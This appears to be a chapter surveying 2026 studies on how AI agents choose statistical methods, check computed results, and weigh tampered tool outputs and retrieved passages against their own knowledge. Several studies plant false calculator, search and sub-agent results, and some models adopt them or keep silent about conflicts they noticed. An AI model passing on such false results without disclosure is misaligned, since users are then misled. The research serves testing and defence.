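Data analysis offers many more ways to compute the wrong thing, because the question seldom determines the method. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) built 425 tasks from published research and teaching materials in economics, biology and medicine. Each task gives an agent a hypothesis and a dataset. The agent must choose a statistical test, run it, report a p-value and decide whether to reject the null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect.

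In one task, the agent had to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the tumour's purity. A few extreme data points made the two look strongly related. GPT-5.4 noticed the outliers but still ran an ordinary linear regression, which outliers can dominate, and reported a significant relationship. A test that uses only the rank order of the values showed no significant relationship.

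GPT-5.4 reached the right decision on 92.9% of the easier tasks and 58.3% of the harder ones. With only two possible decisions, 58.3% isn't far above guessing. When Miao and colleagues also required a p-value close to the reference, its score on the harder tasks fell to 30.5%. This standard is fairly generous, since anything from about 0.008 to 0.05 counts as close to a reference p-value of 0.03. But each task has only one reference analysis, and more than one test may be defensible, so some of the p-values marked wrong may be reasonable.

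The researchers also trained their own agents on simulated datasets with known answers. The larger agent, with 14 billion parameters, made the right decision on 65.8% of the harder tasks. The researchers reviewed the 213 tasks on which the smaller agent failed the stricter test. In 78 of these it specified the statistical model or study design wrongly, including 29 in which it used the wrong method, and in 65 it mishandled flawed data. They found no case in which the software miscalculated the p-value for the analysis the agent chose.

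In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) studied an error in choosing what to predict. Workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate, so they need to know how likely a child is to be reported again if the agency doesn't investigate. Past records include children who received help, which may have lowered their risk. Suppose 40% of a group of similar children would be reported again without an investigation and 10% with one. If the agency investigated half of them, the records would show that 25% were reported again. A program trained on all the records would accurately predict that 25%, but the worker needs to know the 40% risk without an investigation.

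One remedy is to train only on cases that nobody investigated. This works if, among children with the same recorded features, the decision to investigate was unrelated to their underlying risk. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models to write prediction programs for child welfare, health care and job training, and checked whether the code dealt with the problem. With no guidance, six models tested in August 2026 never did so for child welfare or health care, and did so in 20% of the job-training programs. Five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did so in 23% of the child-welfare programs, 2% of the health-care programs and 78% of the job-training programs. The models may have done best on job training because those data are famous in research on cause and effect.

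The prompt was partly to blame because it described the setting without specifying which risk the agency wanted. In 86 of their 150 child-welfare answers, the newer models explained that past decisions had affected the outcomes but didn't correct for this. Of those 86 answers, 63 warned that the program didn't predict what the risk would be without intervention. Such a warning helps an analyst who reads it, but it is lost if another program takes only the number.

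*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) found that stronger models make fewer mistakes about the scope of a question and the choice of variables, but still choose the wrong methods.

### Checks that can catch a wrong formulation

One good check is to run the program on extreme inputs for which the answer is obvious. If machine A makes almost nothing, a defective item almost certainly came from B. The two-line program can't reflect this, because A's share doesn't appear in it. A check on the sign or size of a result works in a similar way. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that integrated $1/x^2$ from −1 to 1 and got −2. The function is positive everywhere, so a negative area is impossible. (The integral is in fact infinite.)

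The evidence for extreme inputs is indirect. Chen and colleagues used the version with shares of 1% and 99% as a training question. Their method has a larger model read a smaller one's mistake and write a new problem that targets it. The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on eight mathematics benchmarks from 48.4% to 52.8%, compared with 51.3% when the larger model wasn't given the mistakes. That suggests such cases help models learn, but it doesn't measure how many errors a model would catch by testing its own programs.

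*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) extends the idea to whole datasets. It shuffles each column separately, which destroys any relationship between them, and asks the agent the same question again. An agent that still reports a relationship didn't get it from the data. This check wouldn't expose the child-welfare error, because a program with the wrong target would also show no relationship in shuffled data.

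A second formulation helps if it reaches the answer by a different route. For the two machines, one could count the defective items in a batch of 10,000. A makes 6,000 items, of which 300 are defective, and B makes 4,000, of which 120 are defective, so A made 300 of the 420 defective items, or 5/7. Counting automatically accounts for each machine's share of production, because it starts with how many items each one made.

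Comparing two formulations of a problem helps little if they tend to share the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only 4% of the time. If the second repeats the first one's mistake in 80% of the cases where the first is wrong, both are wrong 16% of the time, and the comparison misses most of the first one's mistakes.

Running the same agent again looks more like the second case. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examined software bugs that a coding agent failed to fix in all five attempts, without reporting a failure. The five wrong fixes for each bug were much more similar to each other than to fixes for unrelated bugs. Fixes for the same bug will naturally share some features, but the researchers concluded that the agents were settling on one wrong idea. Using a different model may not provide an independent check either. In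 one task from *DARE* (2026), all ten models had the correct documentation and still used a different model configuration from the one requested.

An agent's own tests can share its mistakes too. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 wrong programs for engineering simulations and found that the agents' checks covered too little, applied generic criteria, or relied on the same wrong assumptions as the code. These studies make a strong case against simple repetition, but they don't show how often a truly different method succeeds.

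Units are easier to check automatically. If unemployment rises from 5% to 6%, it has risen by one percentage point or by 20%, and a program can easily report one as the other. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to answer 30 questions from Eurostat data, three times each. When the model was given only the question and the dataset's name, 64.8% of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer with no sign of an error. Adding a description of the dataset's codes and units cut this to 33.3%, mostly by helping the model select the right data.

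Necula then allowed up to three attempts. The model got 76.7% of the answers fully right whether it saw error messages after a failed attempt or just received the original request again. Only a visible failure triggered a new attempt, so a program with the wrong unit never got one. In the runs with error messages, 21 silent errors remained, and six of them were wrong units.

This is evidence that unit errors occur and that a unit check could catch some of them. The check works only if someone has written down the expected unit. In an earlier run, Necula's instructions didn't specify how to write units and rankings, and the scoring marked many correct answers as wrong. A unit check also can't help with the two machines, since 5/8 and 5/7 are both probabilities, which have no units.

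Other automatic checks have similar limits. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inspects each step of a data analysis. For example, it stops an agent from joining two top-five lists without specifying how their rows match, which would produce a table of 25 rows. Over 1,054 tasks, the system made 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for an existing agent. Among delivered answers, errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, but errors in choosing the scope or selecting data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A wrong choice of data can look completely normal, without the incorrect row count that reveals a bad join.

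The best evidence is for stating the quantity before writing any code. Zhang and Coston varied how much the prompt explained, and counted the programs that estimated the right risk. The ranges cover the three settings:

| What the prompt adds | Six older models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–20% | 2–78% |
| How the decision affects outcomes and how people will use the predictions | 51–57% | 99–100% |
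| The same, plus the target in plain words | 56–79% | 99–100% |
| The target in formal notation, plus the assumption needed to estimate it | 93–99% | 100% |
| The target, the assumption and the procedure | 99–100% | 100% |

The newer models needed only a plain description of the situation, while the older ones needed a precise definition, from which most could work out the procedure. Among the older models, plain-language guidance also increased the share of answers that misleadingly claimed to estimate the right risk, from 3.8% to 8.1%, nearly always because the code estimated something else.

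In this experiment, people wrote the statement of what to compute. Results are weaker when the model has to write it. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) tested a model on 174 questions about cause and effect. The model chose the right general strategy for 81.0% of them, named the right causal quantity for 74.7%, and got every part of the specification right for only 37.9%.

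## How far to trust a computed result

A tool can return a wrong result even when the calculation is well specified. Interpreters almost never miscalculate, but stale data, a bug in a library or an attacker can produce a false value that looks normal. The model often has its own answer, or could easily work one out, and then has to choose which to rely on.

### When the model and the tool disagree

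Suppose the model is right about a kind of question with probability $m$ and the tool with probability $t$. Assume that their errors are independent and that they never make the same mistake, so when both are wrong they give different answers. They then agree only when both are right, and disagree with probability $1 - mt$. The chance that the tool is right in a disagreement is

$$P(\text{tool right} \mid \text{disagree}) = \frac{t\,(1-m)}{1-mt}$$

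If a model is right 90% of the time and a tool is right 99% of the time, they disagree on 109 of 1,000 questions. The tool is right in 99 of those disagreements, the model in 9, and neither in 1, so the tool is right in about 91% of them. If the tool is right only 70% of the time, they disagree on 370 questions. The tool is right in 70 of those and the model in 270, so the tool is right in about 19% of them.

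The tool is more likely to be right when $t(1-m)$ is larger than $m(1-t)$, which simplifies to $t > m$. Under these assumptions, the model should use the answer from whichever source is more accurate on this kind of question. An interpreter is much more accurate than the model on 15-digit multiplication, but a search engine with a poor index may be less accurate than the model's memory on a fact that never changes.

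$t$ has to account for errors at every step from the question to the result, including mistakes in the model's program. The model's own answer and the program's are not independent when the model misunderstands the question, because both will then probably be wrong in the same way and agree. The formula counts agreement as proof that the answer is correct, which gives it far too much weight.

### What the result itself reveals

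The 91% is an average over all disagreements, but some results look much worse than others. Let $F$ be a feature of a result, such as a sign that seems impossible. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid F)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid F)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(F \mid \text{right})}{P(F \mid \text{wrong})}$$

When the model disagrees with the 99% tool, the odds that the tool is right start at 99 to 10, a probability of about 91%. Suppose that half of the tool's wrong results and 1% of its right results have a sign that looks impossible to the model. The 1% are cases where the model misjudges what the sign should be. An impossible-looking sign then divides the odds by 50, which lowers the probability that the tool is right from 91% to about 17%. A normal-looking sign raises it from 91% to about 95%.

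Checking the size of a result works the same way. For 4,738 × 6,291, rounding to 5,000 × 6,000 gives 30 million, so a result of 2.98 million can't be right. But a rough estimate won't catch the dropped carry in the earlier example, which gave 29,706,758.

An old schoolroom check does catch the error. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. The digits of 6,291 add up to 18, which is divisible by 9, so the product must be too. The digits of the correct answer, 29,806,758, add up to 45, but the digits of the wrong answer add up to 44. The check detects any change to a single digit except 0 to 9 or 9 to 0, but it misses a reversed sign. A model can therefore find good reason to doubt a result without redoing the whole calculation.

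### The broken calculator

In 2024, Sun and colleagues tested whether models notice such signs. They generated 300 problems like 9 × (20 + 7) and gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a false calculator result with each one. They altered the results in three ways, shown here for a correct answer of 25:

- changing a digit (21)
- adding or removing digits (205)
- reversing the sign (−25)

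The models often copied the calculator's false number and made up steps to justify it. Their accuracy fell as much as 47 points below their best without a calculator. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 did resist answers with reversed signs.

When the models reasoned step by step, a short warning that the tool could be wrong, with a request to verify its output, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4 had less room to improve and went from 86% to 89%. The weaker models could evidently do much of the arithmetic but hadn't used that ability to check the calculator's output.

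The models were also better at spotting a false result than at replacing it. When Sun and colleagues showed them equal numbers of true and false results and asked only whether to accept each one, GPT-3.5 judged 79% correctly without any warning. But its rejections, like those of the other models, depended more on how many characters had changed than on how far off the number was. For most decisions, changing 123 to −123 is a much worse error than changing it to 119, because it shifts the value by 246 instead of 4, yet it adds only one character, while the smaller error replaces two.

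These models are old, and the researchers pasted the calculator's output into the prompt instead of letting the models call it.

### Fourteen models and three tools

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, let 14 newer models call tools themselves and then altered the results the tools returned. The models answered 418 factual questions with web search, summarised 45 documents with a sub-agent (a second language model that reports on one document at a time), and solved 300 arithmetic problems with a code interpreter.

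When the question was who is chancellor of Germany, the plausible false search results named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The unrelated results gave "11", and the invented ones named a "Teslan Fengrave". A false summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind current language models, described the Transformer as using convolution instead of attention. For code, the researchers multiplied or divided every number the program printed by some factor, and also reversed the numbers' signs in half of the problems.

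They measured the adoption rate, which is how often a false value supplied by a tool appears in the final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool, here in at least two of three attempts. These are the averages over the 14 models:

| Tool | False result | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible | 68.0% | 56.4% |
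| Web search | Unrelated | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Web search | Invented | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | Main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code | Wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code | Wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

The code results varied widely between models. With the smaller errors, Muse Glimmer 30B adopted 4.9% of the false values, Gemini 3.7 Flash 8.3% and GPT-5.4-nano 60.4%. OpenAI's four models solved 85–94% of the problems unaided, yet had override rates of 49–60%. Resistance to false code output also didn't carry over to search, where Muse adopted 67.7% of the plausible false answers.

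Models were more sceptical when they had better reason to be. With the smaller errors in code, they adopted 56.3% of false values that kept the correct sign and 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. They adopted 13% of false values for addition, which they do well unaided, and 57% for logarithms. Both differences are in the direction that would be rational under the Bayesian calculation.

Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These adopted 49–59% of the plausible false answers and had override rates of 33–40%. The samples are small (the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14% to 55%), but stronger models clearly have the problem too.

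False results reduce accuracy more when a task uses tools in sequence. In 54 tasks, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. Their accuracy fell from 98–99% with correct results to 20–26% when both tools returned false ones.

Planted errors may be harder to resist than ordinary ones, since researchers design them to fit in. *ToolGate* (2026) looked at errors that image-analysis tools made on their own. In 309 cases, the agent was right before the call and the tool was wrong, and the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). That is well below most of the override rates above, though the task is different and two rounds of automatic labelling disagreed on 35% of the examples.

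Adoption rates also don't show whether the model would have done better without the tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the prompt and the tool calls the same and changing only what the calls returned. In a small trial on grade-school word problems, Qwen2.5-7B got 83% right with a working calculator, 52% when the calculator returned no useful information, and 14% when it returned false numbers. As with the dummy calculator in the "tool-use tax" experiment, the 52% probably understates what the model could do without any tool, so the false numbers probably lowered accuracy by at least 38 points compared with using no tool.

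### The same number from a user

For six of the models, Yang and colleagues put the altered information directly into the prompt, as something the user had found. With search results and summaries this made little difference. With code it changed almost everything:

| Source of the false information | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| User | 77.4% | 36.7% | 1.8% |

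For code, the override rate fell from 39.4% to 0.2%. These models can do the arithmetic and reject a wrong number, but often don't when the number comes from an interpreter they called themselves.

Some of the gap is reasonable, since an interpreter deserves more trust than a number from a stranger. But when the models had the interpreter, they were also told to use it to solve the problem, which might have suggested that its output was the expected answer. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the source. Still, it suggests that the models in the broken-calculator experiment might have behaved differently if they had made real calls.

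### Noticing without correcting

An answer that uses a false result can still include a warning about it. Across search and code, only 4.2% of answers containing a false value did. Muse produced most of these warnings, and 53% of its search answers with a false value included one. Excluding Muse, the overall rate was 1.5%.

The models often detected that something was wrong. Nearly all of them made more calls when the interpreter returned false numbers than when it returned correct ones. Yang and colleagues could also read the full written reasoning of two Qwen models. When these models adopted a false value in the code task, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and had included the correct answer in 73% and 64%. The smaller model gave no warnings in 355 such answers, and the larger one gave 12 in 173.

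The label "conflict" also covers complaints about formatting or rounding, so the first pair of figures is somewhat too high. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a conflict in only 4% of cases, but OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, which could easily leave out a brief doubt.

Rerunning the code may have made things worse, because the researchers used the same factor every time a model ran code on a given problem. A second run returned the same false number and so seemed to confirm it. A test with a known answer would have exposed the fault. The software altered every printed number, so a program that printed 1 would have returned the factor itself, and dividing the false number by that factor would have given the right answer.

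### Is it rational to defer?

High adoption rates aren't necessarily irrational. Suppose a model solves 93% of arithmetic problems by itself and its interpreter fails once in 10,000 runs. By the formula above, the interpreter is right in 99.9% of their disagreements. Deferring to the interpreter is normally an excellent policy, and the models in the experiment weren't told that they were in a situation where it fails.

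Accepting a wrong result was defensible when the error was small, because a model that hadn't done the calculation itself had no reason to reject it. Half of the smaller alterations changed the number by less than about 10%, and when the sign was also right, nothing in the result looked wrong.

An interpreter's reliability is a much weaker reason to trust an absurd result. Suppose it returns a negative product for two positive numbers. A capable model will rarely be wrong about the sign, say once in 10,000 cases. If half of the interpreter's rare faults reverse the sign, the probability that the result is right falls from 99.9% to about 12%. Search has no comparable track record to support a result that gives a chancellor's name as "11". Models rejected most of these absurd results, but they still adopted roughly one in eight of the unrelated answers and one in seven of the code results with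 small errors and reversed signs.

A correct answer can still be uncertain, so it can be reasonable for a model to give it up when search results contradict it. But new search results should count for much less when the fact can't have changed. All 14 models answered correctly without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to a monkey called Albert II after reading altered search results. Over the whole set, the override rate was 54% for facts that never change and 56% for facts that change quickly. That small difference is better evidence of overreliance than the high average rate.

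Checking also costs little compared with being wrong. If the tool is wrong in 9% of disagreements, and its error would reverse the bank clerk's $14 decision, a check that finds the error is worth about $1.30. With the interpreter that fails once in 10,000 runs, the check is still worth about 2 cents, which is more than a one-line program costs to run. A model that has noticed a conflict, as the Qwen models had, can therefore check before deciding whether to trust the tool.

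It is often reasonable for a model to start by deferring to a computed result, but it is much harder to defend keeping an impossible result or ignoring a conflict that a quick test could settle.

### Prompts, labels, training and steering

Yang and colleagues tried several ways to reduce adoption. They first added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. "Compare" told the model to weigh the result against what it already knew, "verify" told it to resolve any conflict with a different kind of check, and "disclose" told it to report conflicts to the user.

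| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

"Compare" reduced adoption most for search and sub-agents, but it also made models less likely to accept correct results. When search results were correct, average accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.9%, and Qwen3-30B's fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. "Verify" barely changed accuracy when results were correct, so it is the better default. The effect varied a lot between models. On code, "verify" cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate from 60% to 31% but didn't change Gemma 4 31B's. These gains are much smaller than the largest ones from the 2024 warning.

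Labels on search results had less effect. When models were told to consider the label, the adoption rate was 70.3% for results marked as low in reliability, 74.9% for those marked as high and 75.4% for unlabelled ones. The models also barely distinguished between sources, adopting false values 72.2% of the time when they were labelled as coming from Reuters and 71.1% of the time when they were labelled as coming from the social network X. Without the instruction, the labels had no clear effect. A Bayesian would respond much more strongly to a trustworthy label of "low".

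Training gave mixed results:

- Training on examples of good behaviour, including some where the model resisted a false result, raised adoption in GPT-OSS-20B from 68.8% to 78.6% and lowered its accuracy with correct results by about 9 points.
- Preference training, which favoured answers that resisted the false value, lowered adoption in all three models tested. The largest drop was 4.7 points, for Qwen3-30B.
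- Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers lowered adoption in one model and slightly raised it in the other two.

The training sets were tiny, with only 327 pairs of answers for preference training, so this is weak evidence about what a large developer could achieve.

The models seem to hold information that would help them. A probe like the one used for When2Tool, applied to a model's hidden states just after the first result came back, distinguished true results from false ones almost perfectly, even among results the model went on to accept. Yang and colleagues then tried steering the models towards the state they were in after false results, by adding a fixed pattern to their hidden states as they wrote. On 100 problems, mild steering lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with false results from 23% to 29%. The strongest steering cut adoption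 to 3%, but accuracy with correct results fell from 100% to 10%. In the other two models, lower adoption brought no similar gain in accuracy.

### Too little trust

Models also reject correct results, so general distrust isn't a solution. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open models trained to mix mathematical reasoning with code. In one problem, the model had to find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to a curve. Its program correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached through its own reasoning. Ignored correct results accounted for at least 15% of the errors in every combination of model and test set.

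One remedy uses the model's confidence in its own code, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to each token of the program. If this confidence is above a threshold, the scaffold inserts a sentence instructing the model to believe the result. If it is below, the sentence instructs the model to reconsider the program or its own reasoning. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points for eight models. Accuracy was worse when the threshold was so low that the model always trusted the result or so high that it never did.

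The interpreter worked properly in this study, so the main uncertainty was whether the program computed the right thing. The model's confidence in its code is useful evidence about that. It would not help detect a tampered interpreter, which could return a false number even when the model was fully confident in a correct program.

### Which checks help

The value of running a tool again depends on why it fails. When the model's answer differs from the 99% tool's, the tool is wrong about 9% of the time. If all its faults are one-off glitches, getting the same result from a second run practically rules out an error. If half of them are persistent, such as a bug that gives the same wrong answer every time, a matching second run only lowers the chance of error to about 5%. If all of them are persistent, the second run adds no information.

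Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, compared four policies on 31 mathematics problems, altering at most one tool result per attempt. Under the first policy, the models had no special way to check. The second made them reconsider their work before submitting it. The other two gave them an optional tool, either a fresh copy of the model that reviewed a result without seeing the earlier reasoning, or a check by a different mathematical operation, such as substituting a root back into its equation. With false results, accuracy was:

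| Policy | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No special check | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Compulsory reconsideration | 100% | 100% |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Optional different operation | 79.3% | 84.6% |

Models seldom used the optional tools, but did well when they used them. They called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 attempts and got all 7 right. They used the different operation in 19 of 55 and got 18 right. These success rates could overstate how well the tools work, because models may have called for help mainly when the error was already obvious. When reconsideration was compulsory, each model wrongly challenged a correct result in one of 31 attempts, but this didn't reduce its accuracy.

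The perfect scores probably won't carry over to harder work. The problems were easy enough to solve mentally, and the fault occurred only once, so repeating the call was enough to fix it. The model repeated the call in 11 of the 55 attempts where it was required to reconsider.

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, separated the benefit of checking from the benefit of trying again. Their benchmark, ToxicBench, has data-analysis tasks in which the source table stays correct but the tool misreports it. For example, the tool may attach the highest revenue to the wrong store. Looking at the original rows would reveal this error, but testing whether the amount is reasonable would not. False results lowered GPT-5.4-mini's success rate by 26 to 39 points, depending on the scaffold.

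They then compared several policies using Claude Haiku 4.5, with one false result per task. A single attempt succeeded on 89% of 118 tasks. Starting over and keeping the second answer succeeded on 100%. Giving the first answer to a second run to check succeeded on only 90%, and adding a detailed checklist raised this to 97%.

A plain second attempt seems to have done at least as well as explicitly checking the first answer. On 20 tasks, the automatic grader gave checking only 80%, but people grading by hand gave it 100%, the same as starting again. The lower automatic score is therefore weak evidence that checking anchors a model to its first mistake. A second attempt roughly doubled the running time, from 17 seconds to 36.

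The second attempt had an advantage, because the fault had already happened and later calls returned correct data. Tao and Yin removed this advantage in an experiment with 24 tasks. When the second stage received correct evidence, starting again succeeded in all 48 runs and reviewing the first answer succeeded in 47 of 48. When the evidence was still false, neither method ever succeeded. In a larger set of 1,572 runs where faults could recur, they found 101 cases in which a model checked the result and still gave the false answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had also returned altered data.

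Zhang and colleagues found the same dependence on later evidence in web search, where rejecting bad evidence helped Qwen2.5-7B only if it had something better to use instead. The model scored 45 out of 100 with good search results and 22 when its searches returned no evidence. It scored between 5 and 10 when the results were misleading throughout, but recovered to 39 when only the early ones were.

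Models can also check too much. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) gives models 324 scenarios in which they work with an unreliable partner and decide whether to rely on it, test it or help it. The prompt states how the partner behaves and what each action costs, so the best choice can be calculated exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 scenarios. The other six models ran many useless tests. In 32 scenarios where testing wasn't worth its cost, Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26.

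In one case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 would have had no value even if they were free, because no outcome could have changed what the model should do next. These models may have erred in the opposite direction from those in the tool experiments because they had an explicit reason to think about trust.

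## Reading what a search brings back

A capable model can check a multiplication by adding up digits, but it can't work out who runs a company by reasoning alone. It has to remember the name or read it somewhere. Retrieval lets the model look the name up, but its answer then depends on whoever wrote the text it finds.

### From question to answer

In retrieval, the model turns the user's question into a query, and a search engine ranks documents by how well they match it. The scaffold then adds passages from the top results to the context, and the model writes an answer.

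One common way to rank passages is to convert the query and each passage into long lists of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. For a query $q$ and a passage $d$, the score is

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The score reflects subject matter, not truth. An old article about a company's former chief executive can match a question about the current one almost perfectly.

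Web search engines usually return titles and short extracts (snippets), and the model chooses which pages to open. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) told GPT-5.6 Luna that the date was August 8, 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model searched PayPal's site once, got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an old article, although Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. The query contained Chriss's name, which favours pages about him over pages that mention only his successor.

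### What search repairs

Search can supply facts that were missing from the training data, appeared there too rarely for the model to learn, or have changed since. It also helps when a question needs several facts. If a model has an 80% chance of recalling each fact, independently of the others, it has only a 41% chance of recalling all four facts that a question needs. The search test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) therefore includes both little-known subjects and questions that chain several facts.

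Walters and colleagues tested search on 225 facts, from football transfers to drug labels, that changed after the models' training data ended. Without search, Luna got 23% of the open questions right, presumably because some of the changes were easy to guess. The researchers then gave Luna and six other model configurations the same ten search results for each fact. This raised their accuracy at judging whether a claim was current by 27 to 42 points, and their accuracy on open questions to 86–95%.

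These figures make search look somewhat better than it is. The researchers added the page with the correct answer whenever it was missing from the top ten results, and they left out questions that a model declined to answer.

Search helps less with facts that don't change, and can even lower accuracy. *SealQA* (2025) uses questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. Search raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 1.6% to 17.2% on fast-changing facts, but lowered it from 21.5% to 17.7% on facts that never change. In *CC-VQA* (2026), retrieval improved accuracy on questions about images by 16.8% overall, but made the model get 10.5% of the questions it had answered correctly by itself wrong. More searching doesn't necessarily help either. *Look It Up* (2025) found that one precise search was efficient for stable facts, while repeated searches for fast-changing information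 helped less and less, often because the queries were poor.

### Why a page is testimony

An interpreter's output follows from the program by fixed rules, so anyone can check it by running the program again. A sentence on a web page is testimony from a writer who may have been mistaken or joking, or whose claim may have been true when written but is now out of date. Repeating the search will usually return the same page, which adds no evidence that the sentence is true.

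The model therefore has to judge how much a claim on a page should change its beliefs. By Bayes' rule, this depends on how much more likely the author would be to write the claim if it were true than if it were false.

Suppose a model initially gives a claim a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A page of this kind would contain the claim 60% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Reading a page that contains the claim therefore triples the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%.

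Five independent pages of the same quality would triple the odds five times:

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 3^5 = 60.75$$

which is a probability of 98%. But if four of the pages had simply copied the fifth, they would add no evidence, and the probability would stay at 43%.

A model usually can't tell which situation it is in, and even a small chance of copying matters a lot. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all five pages share one source and a 90% chance that they are independent. Finding the claim on all five then multiplies the odds by

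$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.6^5}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.2^5} \approx 6.4$$

and the probability is only 62%. Five independent authors would almost never make the same false claim (about 3 times in 10,000), whereas five copies of one page would do so 20% of the time. If the claim is false, the agreement almost certainly comes from copying.

Models seem to count passages without allowing for shared sources. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 kept its remembered answer 91% of the time when two passages supported it and one contradicted it, but only 50% of the time when one supported it and two contradicted it. ChatGPT's figures were 86% and 30%. ChatGPT had itself written many of the passages, so those in the majority often came from a single source.

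Text written by language models makes the problem worse, because later models may retrieve it and treat it as new evidence. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) found that when such text recirculated, false claims persisted, often worded cautiously or attributed to a source.

### Remembered answers against retrieved ones

When the text a model is given contradicts what it learned in training, researchers call this a knowledge conflict. Early experiments suggested that models resolve such conflicts by ignoring the text. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages from which a model had answered correctly and swapped the answer for another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. Asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. Models trained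 on a standard set of questions rarely gave the new name much more than half the time. A model trained on news questions gave the original name up to 75% of the time. Larger models relied on their training more than smaller ones did.

Two years later, Xie and colleagues found that the result depended on how the false passage was made. When they swapped single names, ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly kept their remembered answers, as the earlier models had. They then had ChatGPT write a whole passage in support of the false answer. One described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace, museums and an official website to prove it. Models readily accepted passages like this. When GPT-4 read two of them and nothing else, it kept its remembered answer only 9% of the time. (Some of the remembered answers were wrong to begin with, so not every change was for the worse.)

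*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. Each question came with one document, in which the answer was sometimes altered by varying amounts. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's false answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the document was right, both models used its answer about 90% of the time.

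Models were less likely to accept an altered answer when it was further from their own or when they had been more confident beforehand. When asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg on its own. It accepted the correct 30 mg and an altered 45 mg, but rejected 300 mg. Both tendencies are consistent with Bayes' rule, although the models gave up correct answers at a high rate, 60.8%.

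### Why the experiments disagreed

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers built their tests. Swapping a name leaves signs of the change in the rest of the passage. One of Xie's altered passages made London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument. A model that rejects this passage may be reading it well, whereas a coherent made-up passage gives it no such reason for doubt.

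Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared the effects of a single false sentence and a coherent false passage on the same small models. They switched off individual attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. In Gemma 2B, they identified the four heads whose removal most strengthened the influence of the single sentence. Removing two of those four weakened the influence of the coherent passage. Findings about one kind of text may therefore not apply to the other.

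Training also affects how much models rely on memorized answers. Longpre and colleagues had trained their models on questions with the original answers, which reinforced what the test then contradicted. The models were less likely to repeat original answers that hadn't appeared in training.

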